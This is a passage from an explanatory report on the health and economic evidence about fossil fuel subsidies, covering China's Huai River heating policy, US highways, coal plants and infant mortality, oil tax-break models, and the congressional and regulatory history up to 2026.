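The straight line fitted to the whole country is the weakest of the 2004–2012 estimates because it fits the data noticeably worse than the cubic. The adjusted estimate of 2.0 years deserves more attention. Ebenstein and colleagues predicted each place's life expectancy from its income, education, smoking, climate and other measured characteristics, but not pollution. Predicted life expectancy was 1.2 years lower just north of the river. That difference could be chance, since its standard error was 1.0, but it could also mean that places just north of the river were poorer or less healthy for reasons unrelated to coal. If so, more than a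 third of the 3.1 years is unrelated to the subsidy.

The "local" comparison also covers a wide area. Its band extends 5.9 degrees of latitude, or about 650 kilometres, on each side of the river and contained 93 of the 154 places. Places at its northern and southern edges are about 1,300 kilometres apart, though the method gives them little weight.

Some of the pollution figures are less reliable than the death records. When Ebenstein and colleagues kept only places within 100 kilometres of an air monitor, the jump in PM10 at the river shrank to 17 or 35 micrograms per cubic metre, depending on how they chose the band around the river. The loss of life expectancy stayed at just over three years, so the loss per 10 micrograms is less certain than the loss at the river.

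Gelman thought the 2017 paper was an improvement but was not persuaded that it strongly supported its conclusion. He saw no reason why distance from the river should predict how long people live, so he could not tell what the pattern would have looked like without the coal. He added that officials could sensibly act on air pollution even if no single study was close to certain.

Gelman and Imbens (2025), in *Stable Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity*, make the same criticism of the 2013 study. They do not discuss the 2017 study, but part of their argument applies to it. They were replying to M. R. Albada, who had shown that local straight lines can produce false findings, just as high-degree curves can. They advise researchers to treat a regression discontinuity as an ordinary observational study and adjust for every important difference that existed beforehand. For the Huai River, the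 adjusted estimate of 2.0 years comes closest to this.

Another approach produces much lower figures for China as a whole. *The effect of air pollution on deaths, disease burden, and life expectancy*, part of the Global Burden of Disease project, estimates that air pollution cost the average Chinese person 1.25 years of life in 2017, including 0.84 years from outdoor fine particles. Ebenstein and colleagues calculated that cutting PM10 everywhere to China's strictest standard would save 3.7 billion years of life, or about 2.7 years per person. The two calculations cover different years and different reductions in pollution, and China's air was probably cleaner by 2017. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the Huai River figure may be too high for the whole country.

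The smoke seems most likely to have shortened lives near the river by two or three years, though one year is quite possible. There is much less doubt that it shortened lives at all, because researchers have also linked particles to early death in many other places.

### What the warmth was worth

None of these estimates includes the value of being warm. The heating probably saved some lives, since cold homes are bad for health and free coal left families with more money for food and medicine. Chen and colleagues mention both possibilities but had no data to test them. The life expectancy figures count all deaths, so the 3.1 years is a net loss that already reflects any lives the heating saved. If the heating did save lives, the smoke alone must have shortened life expectancy by somewhat more than 0.64 years per 10 micrograms.

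The figures do not include comfort. The subsidy has given hundreds of millions of people warm rooms in winter, and Feng reports that some Chinese people consider the heating when deciding where to live. A full assessment would weigh this comfort against the years of life lost and the cost of the coal.

The government could have required enough pollution control equipment while still supplying heat, and Chen and colleagues presume that its failure to do so caused the damage. He Guojun, who worked on the 2017 study, told Feng that the research was not a call to abolish the policy and that cities could heat with gas or electricity. By 2017 gas supplied almost all of central Beijing's heating. The city's PM10 level that November was 46 per cent lower than a year earlier, though the weather may have helped. Some other places switched too quickly and ran short of gas, so the environment ministry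 had to let them burn coal again to keep people from freezing.

### Highways and the decline of city centres

American highways are harder to study because no boundary separated areas with highways from areas without them. Cities that got many highways differed from those that got few before construction started. States built some urban highways because people were already commuting from the suburbs, so in those places suburban growth may have caused the highways rather than the other way round.

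Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, avoided this problem by using a federal plan for 37,324 miles of highway, approved in 1947. Officials wanted the highways to connect distant cities and serve national defence, and the law behind the plan did not mention commuting. A city that lay between several other large cities got many planned highways just because of its location. Baum-Snow could therefore use the plan as an instrument, something that affects how many highways a city gets but does not otherwise affect its suburbs.

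He tested whether the plan was independent of suburban growth. Metropolitan areas that grew quickly in the 1940s got more highways by 1990, but the 1947 plan had not assigned them more. The plan did assign more highways to large cities than to small ones, so he controlled for city size when comparing them.

He counted the highways that ran from each city's business district to the suburbs, so a road straight through the centre counted twice. After he accounted for other differences between cities, each extra planned route led to about half an extra built one on average, because cities sent some planned routes around the centre instead. The effect of a built route is therefore about twice that of a planned one. For example, if cities with one more planned route lost an extra 5 per cent of their population, each built route would have caused a loss of about 10 per cent.

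Baum-Snow found that each new highway through a central city reduced the city's population by about 18 per cent. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of 139 large central cities, measured within their 1950 boundaries, fell by 17 per cent, from 44.7 million to 37.1 million. He estimated that without the Interstates it would have grown by 8 per cent, to about 48 million, which is about 11 million more than the actual 1990 population.

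Baum-Snow's estimate for all the cities together is less certain than his estimate for a single highway, because a country with no Interstates is much further from anything he could observe than a city with one highway fewer. He estimates that highways caused about a third of the shift from central cities to suburbs, and other researchers have shown that crime, white flight and school desegregation also contributed.

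Baum-Snow measured the effect of the highways, not of the federal money. Several states had sold bonds to build toll roads before Congress funded the Interstates, and they would surely have built more without federal money. His figures are therefore an upper limit on the effect of the federal programme, unless the money also changed where the roads went.

Brinkman and Lin, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, write that policymakers in the 1950s did not anticipate that highways would make city life worse for people living near them. That may be true of noise and of neighbourhoods cut in two, but not of smog.

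### Extra traffic and health

People who move to the suburbs usually drive more. In 2011 the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner measured the effect of new roads on driving directly, using the 1947 plan as one of their instrumental variables. They found that when an American city lengthened its Interstates by 10 per cent, drivers covered about 10 per cent more miles on them, so the new roads did little to relieve congestion. The planners of 1939 seem to have been right that new roads would attract traffic.

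Neither study measured health, and it is difficult to estimate how much illness the extra driving caused. A family that left the centre of Los Angeles for a distant suburb burned more petrol but may have breathed cleaner air, while people who stayed beside the new highway breathed more exhaust. The damage per mile also changed over time, because a car in 1965 emitted lead and far more smog-forming gas per mile than a car in 1995.

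Janet Currie and Reed Walker measured health more directly in their study of American toll plazas, also in 2011. Electronic tolls let drivers pass without stopping, which reduced queues and exhaust fumes. Premature births among mothers who lived within two kilometres of a plaza fell by about a tenth compared with mothers a little further away. This is good evidence that traffic fumes harmed babies even when American cars were already fairly clean. But Currie and Walker measured the benefit of removing a queue, which doesn't simply scale up to 41,000 miles of highway.

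### Coal power and infant deaths

Coal-fired power stations brought people nearby both electricity and smoke. Between 1938 and 1962, American electricity production grew sevenfold, mainly because companies burned more coal, and they did little to clean their emissions. In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2016) asked whether the electricity helped babies' health more than the pollution harmed it.

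They collected records of 270 coal plants that opened during those years and compared deaths of infants in counties within 30 miles of a plant with deaths in counties 30 to 90 miles away. They chose 30 miles because the pollution fell off sharply at about that distance. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed:

effect of the plant = change in nearby counties − change in counties further away

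Suppose a power plant opens, and infant deaths then fall from 32 to 30 per 1,000 births in nearby counties and from 32 to 29.4 in counties further away. Medicine is improving everywhere, so researchers use the fall in the distant counties to estimate how far deaths would have fallen near the plant if it had not opened. The estimated effect of the plant is the difference, 0.6 extra infant deaths per 1,000 births.

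The actual result was also an average of about 0.6 extra deaths per 1,000 births, an increase of 2.1 per cent, but the effect differed greatly between counties. A new plant clearly raised infant mortality where many homes already had electricity, but had no significant effect where few did, even though it polluted the air there.

Clay and colleagues also studied more than 1,000 new generating units at existing plants. Each extra 100 megawatts of coal capacity added about 0.19 infant deaths per 1,000 births, close to the 0.24 implied by the plant openings. However, new coal capacity was associated with fewer infant deaths before 1950 and more afterwards. Within individual counties, too, capacity added during a plant's first ten years reduced infant deaths, while later additions increased them.

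The likely reason is that getting electricity for the first time changes a household much more than a later increase in supply does. One survey of farms found that families without electricity spent more than ten hours a week fetching water. Electric pumps brought water indoors, so parents could wash their hands, bottles and nappies more often. Refrigerators kept milk from spoiling, and electric lights and cookers replaced the kerosene lamps and coal stoves that had filled homes with smoke. In a county that already had all this, another generator added pollution but few further benefits.

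Several findings support this explanation. In poorly electrified counties, running water and modern stoves became more common after new coal capacity was added. New coal capacity was also better for babies where more families had cooked with coal, and in states where more infants had died of diarrhoea and other bowel infections. Hydroelectric dams, which produce electricity without smoke, reduced infant deaths. Coal plants did more harm in counties downwind of them, as expected if smoke was the cause.

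The study covers only babies, so it leaves out much of the harm. The Chinese evidence, by contrast, concerns adults who breathed dirty air for decades. The plants also affected the comparison counties, since some gained electricity from them and sulphur from a chimney can travel much further than 90 miles. These errors bias the estimate in different directions, so the total effect on health could be larger or smaller than the infant deaths suggest.

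Clay and colleagues studied power plants rather than subsidies, and companies would have built many of the plants without public help. But the results are still useful for judging subsidies. A coal plant built with public money in 1940, in a county with little electricity, would probably have done babies there no harm on balance, while one built in 1955 in a county where every home had power would have killed some babies. Ending the subsidy once most homes had electricity could have avoided much of this harm.

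Clay and colleagues also considered three ways to reduce the smoke without losing the electricity, which were taller chimneys, earlier construction of nearby dams, and fabric filters that catch particles before they leave the plant. Companies could have used all three throughout the period. Each would have cost less than $1 million per infant life saved, and economists estimate that Americans in 1940 were willing to pay about $1 million to prevent a death. This calculation overstates the benefit of taller chimneys because, as at Yokkaichi, they partly move the pollution to people further away. Filters do not have that drawback, and they would have protected adults as well.

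## Economic models of how much the oil tax breaks mattered

The American tax breaks for oil applied nationwide, so economists cannot measure their effect by comparing regions with and without them. Instead, they have used models to estimate how far oil production would fall if the tax breaks were removed. Most have concluded that American output would fall by a few per cent, but one team calculated that nearly half of the country's undeveloped oil was worth drilling only because of subsidies.

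### The basic calculation

A subsidy's effect on output depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to price, which economists measure with elasticities. If producers supply 0.5 per cent more oil when the price rises by 1 per cent, the elasticity of supply is 0.5. If buyers then use 0.5 per cent less, the elasticity of demand is also 0.5, leaving out the minus sign. For a subsidy worth a small share *s* of the price:

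increase in output = *s* × (supply elasticity × demand elasticity) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With a 5 per cent subsidy and supply and demand elasticities of 0.5, output rises by 1.25 per cent (5 × 0.25 ÷ 1). The effect is small because the extra oil lowers the price by 2.5 per cent, which cancels half the subsidy. A small producer selling at a fixed world price keeps the whole subsidy, so its output rises by 2.5 per cent.

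The old American tax breaks were larger than 5 per cent. Cone and colleagues estimate that percentage depletion cost the Treasury about 9 cents for every dollar of oil and gas before 1970, and that the immediate deduction of drilling costs added roughly 4 cents. With the same elasticities, a 13 per cent subsidy would raise output by about 3 per cent in a closed market, or 6.5 per cent at a fixed world price.

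### The Treasury's study of oil reserves

In 1968 the Treasury paid CONSAD, a research company in Pittsburgh, to study how the tax breaks affected the country's proved reserves, the oil that companies had found and could profitably recover. Congress published the results in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Tax Reform Studies and Proposals* (1969).

CONSAD treated reserves like a shop's stock, which the owner increases when selling prices rise relative to the cost of buying and holding goods. Without percentage depletion, a company's after-tax revenue from an extra barrel would fall from about $2.20 to $1.85, or 16 per cent. But companies could deduct more of their exploration costs, which would make reserves about 6 per cent cheaper to hold. Revenue relative to cost would therefore fall by about 11 per cent.

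CONSAD then estimated how much reserves would shrink in response. Lichtenberg and Norgaard (1974), in *Energy Policy and the Taxation of Oil and Gas Income*, point out that CONSAD's own statistics gave elasticities of only 0.02 to 0.17. CONSAD used 0.27 to be safe, which gave a fall in reserves of about 3 per cent. Ending the immediate deduction of drilling costs would cut reserves by 1.9 per cent if companies could spread those costs over ten years, or 4 per cent if they had to spread them over 25. Ending both tax breaks would cut reserves by 7.1 per cent.

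CONSAD intended these figures as upper limits. It assumed that oil companies would bear the whole tax increase, although they could probably have passed some of it on to motorists through higher prices or to landowners through lower royalties. Smaller reserves also might not have reduced production, because state regulators were already restricting output to support the price, and about 40 per cent of the industry's capacity stood idle.

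Exploration may have responded more strongly. The economist Edward Erickson, cited by Lichtenberg and Norgaard, estimated in 1968 that a 10 per cent rise in price led to 9 per cent more oil discoveries. His estimate covers only wells in unproven areas, a small part of all drilling, so it does not contradict CONSAD's. Even on CONSAD's generous assumptions, percentage depletion was an expensive way to increase reserves. Lichtenberg and Norgaard calculate that it cost the Treasury about $1.45 a year for each extra barrel, whereas the government could have kept a barrel in one of its own oil fields for 9 to 32 cents a year.

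### The value of an early deduction

Later economists often divided the annual cost of the tax breaks by the number of barrels produced and treated the result as a subsidy per barrel. Allaire and Brown used this method in 2009 and found that ending most of the tax breaks would raise the world oil price by only about 10 cents a barrel in 2030.

Metcalf (2016), in *The Impact of Removing Tax Preferences for U.S. Oil and Natural Gas*, uses a thought experiment to show why this method understates the effect. In it, an industry drills the same number of identical wells every year. If the government made companies spread their drilling deductions over the life of each well, larger deductions on old wells would eventually offset smaller ones on new wells. The Treasury would then collect the same tax each year as before, so the tax break would seem to be worth nothing. But a company deciding whether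 to drill would have to wait years for deductions it used to get at once.

Metcalf therefore asked what fall in the oil price would hurt a new well as much as losing the tax break. If the company can deduct the whole cost of the well at once, the simplest version of his answer is:

equivalent fall in price = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) × *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

Here *t* is the tax rate, *r* is the company's required annual return, and *d* is the annual rate at which the well's output declines. With a tax rate of 40 per cent and a required return of 15 per cent, losing the immediate deduction has the same effect as an 11.8 per cent fall in price for a fracked well whose output declines by 70 per cent a year. For an offshore well whose output declines by 20 per cent a year, it has the same effect as a 28.6 per cent fall, because the company would wait longer for its deductions.

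In a more detailed model, Metcalf removed the two old tax breaks and a newer deduction for domestic manufacturing. For the kind of well that produces three-quarters of American oil, this had the same effect as a 14 per cent fall in the oil price. Earlier research had found that drilling falls by 0.6 per cent when the price falls by 1 per cent, so he estimated that companies would drill about 9 per cent fewer oil wells. Output would fall less than drilling, because companies would give up their least productive wells first.

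Once the world market had adjusted, American oil output would be 4 to 5 per cent lower. The world oil price would rise by less than 1 per cent, adding at most two cents to a gallon of petrol. The published version, Metcalf (2018), gives the same range for output.

The effect today is probably smaller. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding Oil and Gas Subsidies* (2026) still lists both old tax breaks, but in 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent, which made every deduction worth less. If the combined federal and state rate is now about 26 per cent, Metcalf's simple formula gives a price effect of 6.2 per cent for the fracked well, about half the earlier figure.

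### Modelling individual oil fields

Erickson, Down and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of subsidies to fossil fuel companies on United States crude oil*, took each oil field's costs and expected output from an industry database and calculated the field's return with and without a dozen federal and state subsidies.

Some of these subsidies lay outside the tax system. In Texas, for instance, the modelling assumed that companies guaranteed only about $750 per well towards clean-up costs of about $100,000, so the public bore the risk that a company would go bankrupt before it closed its wells. The immediate deduction of drilling costs was still the largest source of support.

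Erickson and colleagues found that, at an oil price of $50 a barrel, subsidies made nearly half of new oil investments profitable. The subsidies could add 17 billion barrels to American output over the next few decades, and burning that oil would release 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In an earlier draft, *Effect of government subsidies for upstream oil infrastructure on U.S. oil production*, they estimated almost 20 billion barrels and 8 billion tonnes.

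American wells produced about 3.4 billion barrels of oil in 2015. At that rate, 17 billion barrels would be about a sixth of 30 years' output, which is three to four times the share that Metcalf estimated.

*How subsidies aided the US shale oil and gas boom* (Erickson and Achakulwisut, 2021) applied a similar method to 2,450 oil and gas fields that began producing between 1998 and 2019. It estimated what each field would have been worth when its owners decided to develop it, using the oil and gas prices of the time. From 2007 to 2014, when oil cost more than $60 a barrel, less than 10 per cent of new oil depended on the three main federal tax breaks. In 2016, after prices had fallen, more than 30 per cent of new oil projects depended on them.

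### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Support removed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury Department (CONSAD) | Both old tax breaks | Reserves up to 7.1% smaller |
| Metcalf | Three federal tax breaks | US oil output 4% to 5% lower |
| Erickson and colleagues | A dozen federal and state subsidies | 17 billion fewer barrels at $50 a barrel |
| Erickson and Achakulwisut | Three federal tax breaks | Less than 10% of new oil lost above $60 a barrel; more than 30% of new oil projects lost in 2016 |

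The price of oil explains much of the disagreement. If a field needs $55 a barrel to break even without subsidies and $48 with them, companies will drill it at $50 only if they get the subsidies. At $80 they would drill anyway, and the subsidies would only add to their profit. Many American fields were close to breaking even at $50, so a small change in tax could affect the production of a large amount of oil. Metcalf's figure for how drilling responds to price came from data covering prices from $20 to $90, so it averages out these differences.

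Estimates based on individual fields can also exaggerate how much oil production would be permanently lost without subsidies. A company that decides not to drill a field when oil is $50 a barrel still has the oil, and may drill for it when the price reaches $70. Erickson and Achakulwisut acknowledge that some projects that needed subsidies in one year might have gone ahead without them in another.

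Companies value an early deduction more when they require a higher return. In Metcalf's simple formula, cutting the required return from 15 to 10 per cent reduces the price effect for a fracked well from 11.8 to 8.3 per cent. At a required return of 1 per cent, the price effect is less than 1 per cent. Erickson and Achakulwisut used 10 per cent for companies but, based on Treasury bonds, put the American government's rate in 2009 far below 1 per cent. They estimated that the tax breaks added more than $30 billion to the value of the fields that companies approved that year, whereas the government put the cost of the tax breaks at $2 billion. Metcalf found a smaller effect than Erickson, Down and colleagues, but the required return cannot explain the difference because he used a higher rate than they did.

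Both sides of the political argument have reasons to favour a large estimate. The industry uses large estimates to defend the tax breaks, while environmental groups can use them to argue for abolition. The consultants Wood Mackenzie, working for the American Petroleum Institute, estimated that ending the immediate deduction of drilling costs would cut long-run oil and gas output by 14 per cent. Metcalf criticises industry studies for relying on private databases and unexplained assumptions. Erickson and colleagues also used a private database, but they published their method in detail.

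### From less American oil to less carbon dioxide

If American companies produce less oil, the price rises and producers elsewhere sell more. Suppose the United States produces a tenth of the world's oil, and a 1 per cent price rise increases supply in every country by 0.5 per cent and reduces demand by 0.5 per cent. If ending the tax breaks reduces what American companies would supply at the old price by 5 per cent, world supply at that price falls by 0.5 per cent, which raises the price by 0.5 per cent. American output ends up 4.75 per cent lower, but world oil consumption falls by only 0.25 per cent because other countries replace almost half of the lost American output.

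Metcalf also found that other producers would replace about half of the lost oil if OPEC, the exporters' group, responded to the higher price. If OPEC instead kept a fixed share of the market, other producers would not make up the loss overall, but world consumption would still fall by less than 1 per cent.

Erickson and colleagues estimate that burning the subsidised oil would release 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If other oil would have replaced half of that oil without the subsidies, the subsidies would add only about 3 billion tonnes over several decades, roughly what the world now emits from fossil fuels in a month.

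The tax breaks also cover natural gas wells, which complicates the calculation. Metcalf estimated that ending the tax breaks would raise American gas prices by 7 to 10 per cent. Power companies would then burn more coal, which emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas per unit of electricity, although methane leaks from gas wells narrow the difference in their warming effect.

The National Academies' *Energy-Related Tax Expenditures* (2013) modelled the whole American energy system to estimate what would happen if Congress ended percentage depletion alone. In the main scenario, carbon dioxide emissions from 2010 to 2035 fell by 37 million tonnes out of 141 billion, or 0.03 per cent. In three other scenarios they rose, by as much as 0.2 per cent if oil was expensive. The committee concluded that the effect was very small and could go in either direction. By then, only smaller producers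 could use percentage depletion, and at a rate of 15 per cent, so the result is a poor guide to the allowance's effect when every producer could deduct 27.5 per cent.

### The 1920s to the 1950s

Models of today's least profitable wells also do not account for how much the tax system and the oil market have changed. Metcalf's formula includes the tax rate as *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is 0.15 at the 13 per cent corporate rate of the 1920s and 0.89 at the 47 per cent rate in force at the start of 1951. For the same well, the immediate deduction therefore gave about six times as strong an incentive to drill in early 1951 as in the 1920s.

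The United States also produced about two-thirds of the world's oil in the 1920s and about half in 1950, so other countries could not have replaced lost American oil as easily as they could now. But from the 1930s, several states limited how much oil companies could pump. Lichtenberg and Norgaard report that economists saw these limits as a sign that the industry had drilled too many wells. The tax breaks may therefore have paid for a lot of unnecessary drilling without greatly increasing the amount of oil people burned.

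People's response to cheap fuel also grows over time, as they replace furnaces, buy cars and move house. If both elasticities were 1.5 instead of 0.5, a 13 per cent subsidy would raise output by almost 10 per cent instead of 3. Investments made in those years could also lock in high demand later.

Some alternatives to fossil fuels may have been used less for this reason. Lichtenberg and Norgaard note that gas heaters almost entirely replaced the solar water heaters once used in homes in the southern states. They also cite a study by Tybout and Löf, based on 1961 costs, in which combined solar and electric heating was cheaper than all-electric heating in six of eight American locations. Solar heating was much less competitive with gas. Lichtenberg and Norgaard blame this partly on tax breaks worth about 15 per cent of the price of oil and gas, but they accept that the fuels were cheap anyway.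 Gas also replaced coal in many American homes after the war, so cheaper gas may have reduced smoke in cities.

The tax breaks were probably too small to affect driving much. Between 1950 and 1977 they averaged less than half a cent per litre of oil in 1977 dollars, and petrol cost about 16 cents a litre in 1977. Even if drivers had received the whole benefit, petrol would have been less than 3 per cent cheaper. With a high demand elasticity of 1, they would have bought less than 3 per cent more. New roads and suburbs probably did far more to increase driving.

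Better evidence on the early decades would have to come from records of the time. Erickson and Achakulwisut could not reliably measure how many fields depended on subsidies even in the early 2000s, because their data were poor before 2004 and left out fields that companies had considered but never developed. For the 1920s to the 1950s, historians could search company archives for drilling proposals that managers rejected, and check whether the proposals they approved would have been rejected without the tax breaks.

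Economists could also compare large and small oil companies before and after 1975, when Congress ended percentage depletion for the largest companies but kept it for smaller ones. If percentage depletion encouraged drilling, the large companies should have cut back their drilling relative to the small ones. However, the effect of the tax change would be hard to isolate, because oil prices had just soared and federal price controls treated producers differently.

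State petrol taxes could help show how drivers responded to fuel prices in the 1920s, because states introduced them at different times between 1919 and 1929. Oregon's first tax, one cent a gallon, was worth about 3.5 cents in 1977 money, roughly twice the later value of the oil tax breaks per gallon. If such taxes barely reduced driving, the tax breaks can hardly have increased it much by lowering the price of petrol. The most useful evidence would come from the first months of each tax, before the roads it paid for had encouraged more driving.

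## What happened to the subsidies once the harms were known

Congress cut the percentage depletion allowance in 1969 and again in 1975, while scientists were learning how exhaust harmed people and tracking the rise of carbon dioxide. But the politicians who wanted the cuts mostly complained that the allowance was unfair and expensive, rather than citing this research. Climate change became a regular argument for repeal only under Barack Obama, who failed to persuade Congress.

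### Percentage depletion in Congress

In January 1950 President Truman told Congress that he knew of no tax loophole "so inequitable" as the depletion allowance. In his message (Truman Library 1950), he described an oil operator who earned almost $1 million a year from other businesses but paid less than $100,000 in income tax over five years. Truman wanted to close such loopholes to pay for cuts in wartime sales taxes, and he did not mention pollution.

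Truman's Treasury wanted to cut the percentage depletion rate to 15 per cent, rather than repeal the allowance, and to make companies subtract their drilling deductions from a well's income before calculating depletion. The Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation gave the example of a property with $1 million of gross income, $250,000 of running costs and $200,000 of drilling costs. The two changes would have raised its taxable profit from $275,000 to $430,000. When producers said they needed the allowance because oil was risky, the committee's staff replied that investment funds, which usually avoid big gambles, held more shares in oil and gas than in any other industry. Congress kept the rate, and in 1951 it extended percentage depletion to sand, gravel and oyster shells.

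The 1969 law cut the rate for oil and gas to 22 per cent, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970). Some accounts give 23 per cent, which was the Senate committee's figure. The House had voted for 20. On 1 December the Senate voted 62 to 30 against restoring the old rate (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 141*). It then rejected the House's lower figure by 52 to 38 (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 142*).

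The Joint Committee on Taxation explained the law as a response to tax avoidance, noting that 154 people with incomes of $200,000 or more had paid no federal income tax for 1966. Within days of approving it, Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Members still treated oil taxation as a separate subject from the environment.

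By 1975 oil prices had soared and voters were angry about oil company profits. The House voted to end percentage depletion for nearly all oil and gas, with exceptions for some gas sales (Voteview, *94th Congress > House > Vote 21*). The final law ended it only for the large companies that also refined or sold oil. Independent producers could still use it for a limited number of barrels a day, at a rate that fell to 15 per cent by 1984. A few kinds of gas still qualify for a 22 per cent rate (Counsel Stack, *Limitations on percentage depletion in case of oil and gas wells*).

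President Reagan's tax reform plans covered percentage depletion and the immediate deduction of drilling costs, but both survived the 1986 reform. The largest companies now deduct 70 per cent of their drilling costs at once and the rest over five years.

President Obama asked Congress every year to end both tax breaks, and his Treasury connected the request to climate change. In May 2011, 52 of the 100 senators voted to take up a bill to end tax breaks for the five biggest oil companies, but the motion needed 60. President Biden's repeated proposals to end the tax breaks also failed.

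| Years | Proposal | Result | Main argument for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1951 | Cut the rate to 15% | Rate unchanged | Fairness and revenue |
| 1969 | Cut the rate to 20% (House) or 23% (Senate) | Rate cut to 22% | Tax avoidance by the rich |
| 1975 | End the allowance for nearly all oil and gas | Ended for the largest companies | Oil company profits |
| 2009–2024 | End both old tax breaks | Both unchanged | Climate and revenue |

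Recent bills have different aims. A 2025 Senate bill would make companies spread their drilling deductions over time and would end many other kinds of fossil fuel support, according to the text on congress.wiki. In August 2026 Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, an oil state, proposed a narrower bill to end tax breaks for drilling abroad. *Heinrich Proposes Bill That Would End Tax Breaks for Oil and Gas* (Bramwell 2026) quotes his argument that the tax code should not reward companies for investing abroad "instead of here at home", which, if anything, favors more American drilling.

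### The 2025 budget law

The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 left both old tax breaks unchanged, according to the accounting firm Moss Adams' guide *How the New Tax Law May Benefit the Oil and Gas Industry* (2025). It also made the drilling deduction more useful to big companies. Since 2023, corporations with profits above $1 billion had owed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits in their accounts. The new law lets oil companies subtract their drilling deductions from those profits before calculating the tax, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). If this reduces a company's profit subject to the minimum tax from $2 billion to $1.6 billion, the tax falls from $300 million to $240 million.

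*One Big Fossil Fuel Handout* (Merkley, 2026) lists the law's other benefits for fossil fuels and estimates their total at more than $3.5 billion a year. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, opposes the law, but most of his figures come from Congress's own estimators or independent researchers.

| Change in the 2025 law | Estimated cost or benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
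| Larger tax credit for carbon dioxide that companies inject to push out more oil | $14.2 billion |
| Lower royalties on oil and gas from federal land and waters | $12 billion saved by companies |
| Wider tax exemption for energy partnerships | $3.2 billion |
| Ten-year delay to a charge on methane emissions | $1.5 billion |
| New tax credit for coal used in making steel | $1.5 billion |
| Lower royalties on coal from federal land | $1.2 billion |
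| Drilling deductions under the minimum tax | $0.4 billion |

Congress created the carbon dioxide credit in 2008 as a response to climate change, to encourage companies to store the gas underground. The credit originally paid more for permanent storage than for using the gas to extract oil, but since 2025 both uses have earned the same amount. Lower coal royalties do not guarantee more mining. At a large sale of federal coal in Montana in October 2025, the only bid was about a tenth of a cent per ton, and the government rejected it.

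### The American finding on greenhouse gases

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency formally concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" required the agency to limit emissions from cars, and similar findings supported limits for power stations and oil wells. In February 2026 the agency withdrew the finding and all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, 2026).

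Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program summarises the agency's reasons for the repeal. The agency now believes that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with immediate and direct local or regional effects, which would exclude carbon dioxide. It also considers emissions from new American vehicles too small to endanger anyone, and regulation costly and futile. When it proposed the repeal in 2025, it also argued that the science was too uncertain, using a report by five scientists chosen by the energy department. A court later ruled that the department had broken the law requiring open meetings and balanced membership. The final decision rested on the legal and practical arguments, so the government did not have to show that the science of 2009 was wrong.

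Twenty-four states and several cities and counties have asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the repeal. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a climate-sceptic blog. In September the agency also repealed its 2024 carbon limits for power stations and proposed removing the remaining ones. *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026) reports that states, cities and health groups are challenging that repeal too.

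Withdrawing the finding lets carmakers and power companies emit more carbon dioxide without paying for the damage. This adds to the implicit subsidy, although no company gets a tax break from it.

### International promises

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies, partly because of climate change. They set no firm date and left each government to decide which of its subsidies were inefficient. In 2016 the leaders of the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, set a deadline of 2025.

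The G7 missed its 2025 deadline for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies. According to TPI Centre's *Fossil fuel subsidies after 2025* (2026), a commentary from a research group at the London School of Economics, subsidies fell somewhat between 2015 and 2020, almost doubled in 2021 and peaked during the energy crisis of 2022. By 2024 they were back at about their 2015 level, mainly because governments had ended emergency help with fuel bills. Oil cost more in 2024 than in 2015, so the similar totals may hide some real reform. But of the 71 countries the TPI Centre assesses, only Austria, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Slovenia still have a deadline for phasing out their subsidies. Canada, Germany and Italy let their 2025 deadlines pass without setting new ones.

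In 2026 the Iran war disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and governments again turned to price caps and fuel subsidies. Most governments in developing countries are raising subsidies to protect people from higher prices. A price cap can create a subsidy without a new vote. If the government holds petrol at 90 cents a litre and the supply cost rises from 85 cents to $1.20, there is now an explicit subsidy of 30 cents a litre. Removing the cap would then raise the price by a third while people are already short of money.

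The Coalition on Phasing Out Fossil Fuel Incentives Including Subsidies, which 12 countries launched in 2023, now has 17 members. Each must publish a list of its subsidies within a year of joining and, within two years, publish a plan for ending them. Outsiders can at least check whether a country has done this, which they could not easily do with the G20's promise.

### The latest totals

| Compiled by | What it counts | Amount |
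|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | Fuel sold below its supply cost, worldwide | $725 billion |
| IMF, 2024 | Mainly untaxed damage from fuel, worldwide | $6.7 trillion |
| OECD and International Energy Agency, 2024 | Government support measures and low fuel prices, worldwide | $916 billion |
| Oil Change International, 2025 | US federal support for producing oil, gas and coal | $34.8 billion a year |
| Taxpayers for Common Sense, fiscal years 2025–2029 | 11 US tax provisions for oil and gas | $51 billion, or about $10 billion a year |
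| Joint Committee on Taxation, fiscal years 2025–2029 | The two old US tax breaks only | $5.7 billion, or about $1.1 billion a year |

*Fossil Fuel Industry Receives $35 Billion Each Year in Government Handouts* (2025), by the campaign group Oil Change International, gives the highest American total. It counts tax breaks, cheap access to public land, regulatory loopholes and the cost of cleaning up after the industry. Merkley's similar total of $34.5 billion does not confirm the group's figure, because he started from its estimate and added the cost of the 2025 law.

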